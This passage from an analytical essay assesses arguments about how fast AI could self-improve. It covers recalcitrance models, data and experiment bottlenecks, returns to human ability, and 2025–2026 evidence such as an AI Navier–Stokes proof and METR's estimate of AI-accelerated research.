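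Lawrence accepts that machines may already predict people's behaviour better than people can, but he attributes this to large amounts of data rather than superior intelligence. He sees the Facebook results as a reason to worry about who holds personal data now, and as little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Sotala can reply that the friends also had plenty of information, often from years of acquaintance, and used it slightly less well.

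### Returns to ability among humans

If humans were close to the limit of useful intelligence, differences between very able people should hardly matter. Sotala tests this with the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people in the United States for several decades. Two papers compared the top and bottom quarters of participants within the most able 1% of the population.

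| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | – | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

The benefits of ability evidently continue well into the top 1%. The figures are correlations, so some of the differences may come from schooling, ambition or encouragement. They also measure career success, not accuracy in prediction. Small differences in ability can lead to large differences in success, because universities have a limited number of tenured posts and a candidate who is only slightly better than the others can win one.

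The same would apply to an AI that competed with people for money or influence. Even if the best human forecasters were already close to the limit, a slightly more accurate AI could repeatedly profit from the difference, provided its rivals could not copy its forecasts.

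## Must learning from the world be slow?

Even an AI with room to improve would improve slowly if its feedback came slowly. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) adopts Matt Mahoney's idea that intelligence depends on both computing resources and knowledge. Hibbard thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely because knowledge can grow only at a limited rate and gaining it requires interaction with the world. He doesn't expect computing resources to explode either, because the first human-level AI will probably already need computers that few institutions can afford, and use them fairly efficiently.

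He still expects the leading AIs to pull ahead. A more intelligent AI would earn its owners more money, which they would spend on more intelligence, so a few large AIs could come to shape the world even in a slow takeoff. But governments would have time to notice them, since an AI that needs vast resources and contact with the world is hard to hide.

### Recalcitrance

Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a related objection with equations. He starts from Bostrom's model of takeoff:

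dI/dt = O/R.

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving it), and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. An AI that works on itself adds to O, so Benthall sets O = αI + β, where αI is the AI's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If R is a constant k, the rate of growth is (αI + β)/k. It rises as intelligence rises, and the solution is exponential:

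I(t) = (I₀ + β/α) · exp(αt/k) − β/α.

But recalcitrance might rise too, for example because the system finds the easy improvements first. If R = γI + δ, then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/(γI + δ).

As I becomes large, β and δ stop mattering and the rate approaches the constant α/γ. Intelligence then grows only linearly, because when the AI's effort doubles, so does the difficulty of the next improvement.

To see how much depends on R, suppose an AI starts at I = 1, gets no outside help, and would double its intelligence in a year if R stayed at 1.

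| Recalcitrance | Rate of growth | I after 1 year | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as I rises (R = 1/I) | 0.69 · I² | 3.3 | infinite after 1.4 years |
| Constant (R = 1) | 0.69 · I | 2.0 | 1,024 |
| Rises with the square root of I | 0.69 · √I | 1.8 | 20 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 0.69 | 1.7 | 7.9 |

The last three cases are close together after one year and very far apart after ten. Early measurements of a takeoff would therefore give little evidence of how far it will go.

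Benthall thinks linear growth would rule out an intelligence explosion and make AI much less dangerous. But linear growth isn't necessarily slow. If α/γ were ten times the human level per year, AI would be far above human level within months. His model usefully shows that an explosion needs an assumption about recalcitrance, but it doesn't estimate how long growth would take.

Bostrom considers the case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and supports it with Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) objects that this misreads the history. Bostrom's argument requires roughly constant effort, but semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more money and labour. Thorstad compares research to fishing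 in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He thinks the growing difficulty comes from the problem itself, so it would remain if AI replaced human researchers.

He also denies that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but it is implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

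The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look because they depend on the scale used to measure skill. Both games use Elo ratings, in which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. So a program that gains the same number of points every year improves its odds exponentially. Its "intelligence" grows linearly if we measure it by rating, but exponentially if we measure it by odds.

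### What a perfect reasoner still lacks

Benthall then asks how recalcitrant prediction is. He models a predictor with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior, the probability the predictor gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. Such a predictor can improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It can compute the formula more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
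- **Speed.** It can compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It could start from better expectations, but it has no intelligent way to choose them, because any good reason for a change would come from data.
- **Data.** There is no upper limit to this kind of improvement, but collecting data requires contact with whatever the predictor is studying.

He concludes that an AI cannot improve its predictions much by rewriting itself, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

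Accuracy and speed do have ceilings, but their existence doesn't show how close any actual system is to them. The point about priors is true by definition, since Benthall counts everything a system learns as data. In practice, a system that has studied one field often starts the next with better expectations. This leaves data, whose recalcitrance he lists as unknown, so his conclusion depends mostly on a quantity he doesn't estimate.

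He is right that reasoning cannot replace data. Suppose a drug cures 60% of patients and a researcher wants to distinguish this from a cure rate of 50%. Each patient's result adds on average

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3, so the researcher needs about 150 patients. If the only information is whether each patient recovered, no intelligence can do better on average. A more capable researcher might think of measuring something more informative, or find 150 suitable patients in existing records.

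### Learning without waiting

Sotala's reply to Hibbard relies on such records. Chess players, for example, spend more time guessing grandmasters' moves in published games than playing live opponents. This is tiring, and they can only keep it up for limited periods, but an AI with enough computing power could study everything it observes this way. AlphaGo became strong by studying human games and playing against itself, with little need for human opponents.

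An AI can also study many games at once. A million one-minute games would take almost two years one after another, but only 100 minutes on 10,000 machines. But ten one-year trials, each designed around the result of the one before, take ten years however many machines there are. Greater intelligence might reduce the number of trials, perhaps from ten to four, but each would still last a year.

Thorstad makes a more general point about such bottlenecks, which he takes from Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If part of a process resists acceleration, it limits the speed of the whole:

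overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that goes to steps AI can accelerate, and s is how many times faster it makes them. If p is 0.9, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if those steps take no time at all. Thorstad expects energy supply, mining and factory construction to be among the bottlenecks. He is right that one slow step is enough to prevent an unlimited acceleration. But a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, which most people would call fast.

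Sotala expects slow steps in learning physics, but thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without interacting with the outside world, except to look for material. Social skills are harder to classify, because an AI needs outside data to correct its model of people. He suggests it could test its predictions on videos, forums, e-mail lists and blogs, and learn more from psychology papers and guides to social skills. The main delay would then be the time it takes to find, download and process this material.

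This works for predicting what people ordinarily do, but less well for predicting how they would respond to something nobody has tried, such as a new kind of persuasion by an AI. The records lack those responses, just as Larrick and Feiler's manager never learned how the applicants she rejected would have done. An AI could fill the gap by experimenting on many people at once. The experiments would be quick if they measured clicks, but finding out whether someone would stay loyal for a year would take a year.

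### Learning from less

The wait would be shorter if an AI needed fewer observations. Sotala thinks this is possible because people already differ greatly in how fast they learn. Child prodigies reach a professional level before they have had time to practice as much as an adult, and they tend to have exceptional working memories and pay unusual attention to detail. In a study of children learning instruments, those who already played another instrument learned faster, perhaps partly because reading music no longer took up their working memory. Some children made far fewer mistakes the second time they played a piece, while slower learners seemed not to notice or remember their mistakes. The careers of mathematically precocious youth also suggest that greater ability still helps even among the most able.

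Sotala infers from this that an AI with a larger working memory and better control of attention might learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data". The evidence makes it plausible that learning can get faster, but it all comes from comparisons between humans, so it can't show how much faster an AI could learn than the fastest human learners.

So far AI has mostly succeeded by using more data than people do. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3.5 billion words in 80 years, while large language models are trained on trillions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models learn far more subjects than any person does, and once trained they can often pick up a new task from a few examples. Still, their abilities are not evidence that AI learns from less data than people overall. The need for data hardly matters in mathematics, where an AI can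 generate as many exercises as it needs, but it matters a great deal in medicine, where each observation may require a patient and several months.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Sotala's prediction about mathematics has held up well. In 2017 he wrote that theorem provers could often identify which steps were valid but not which were worth taking, and that combining them with the "artificial intuition" of deep reinforcement learning might eventually give superhuman mathematical ability. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. According to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and formal verification took another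 17. The formal version is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The 88 hours don't include the time people spent developing the earlier mathematics that the agents could use. How much the agents owed to recent human work is part of the controversy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) mentions. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. On either account, the result fits Sotala's argument, because the agents could build on what people had already learned and needed no new observations of the world. No number of agents could have determined by reasoning alone whether real water behaves as the equations predict near a singularity, because that requires experiments.

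Automatic checking also helps train language models. Developers give a model many problems in mathematics or programming, have a program check its answers, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. This is practice with the rapid and unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Much of computer security offers similar feedback, because a researcher can test an attack on a copy of the target. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses they had found.

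Drug development is very different. Thorstad reports that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He attributes the decline to good ideas becoming harder to find. AI may well help find them, but a trial that measures survival after five years still takes at least five years.

Software has slow steps too. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Thorstad's bottleneck could produce this pattern. If coding had taken up 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, the formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.3. This is only an illustration, because coding activity is not the same as coding speed. But the software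 case shows how a field can have quick feedback on each piece of work and much slower feedback on whether anyone wants the product.

### Is AI research a fast field?

Takeoff speed depends especially on AI research, because faster progress there would improve AI in every other field. Some feedback in AI research is quick, because code either runs or fails and researchers can test many ideas on small models at the same time. But they can't be sure how an idea works in the largest models without a long training run on expensive chips, and they may need the results of one run before they can plan the next.

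In February 2026 the AI Futures Project expected such inputs to slow progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure the group later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the same takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Without counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take longer than that, because training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly.

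By November the group thought AI was helping a lot. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. On an index that combines many test scores, METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence for this.

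METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without any AI. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

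These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would value more than all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change in August. The forecasts then shifted a lot because of a single investigation of one company, and the key figure in that investigation is partly a guess.

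The estimate is good evidence against the view that AI research is too slow for AI to accelerate, but much weaker evidence about how far the acceleration can go. By Thorstad's formula, a speed-up of 1.7 requires only that AI can accelerate about 41% of the work, and the other 59% might be training runs that take as long as before. Most of the tests in METR's index also have clear goals and checkable results, so they measure progress where feedback is best. The figures are compatible even with Benthall's linear model, in which growth can speed up for a while before settling at a constant rate.

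Sotala also raised the need for new ideas as a possible obstacle, in both 2017 and 2025. The Navier–Stokes proof makes this obstacle less serious than it seemed then. If AI can find such ideas itself, progress doesn't have to wait for people to have them, though it may still have to wait for training runs to show which ones work.
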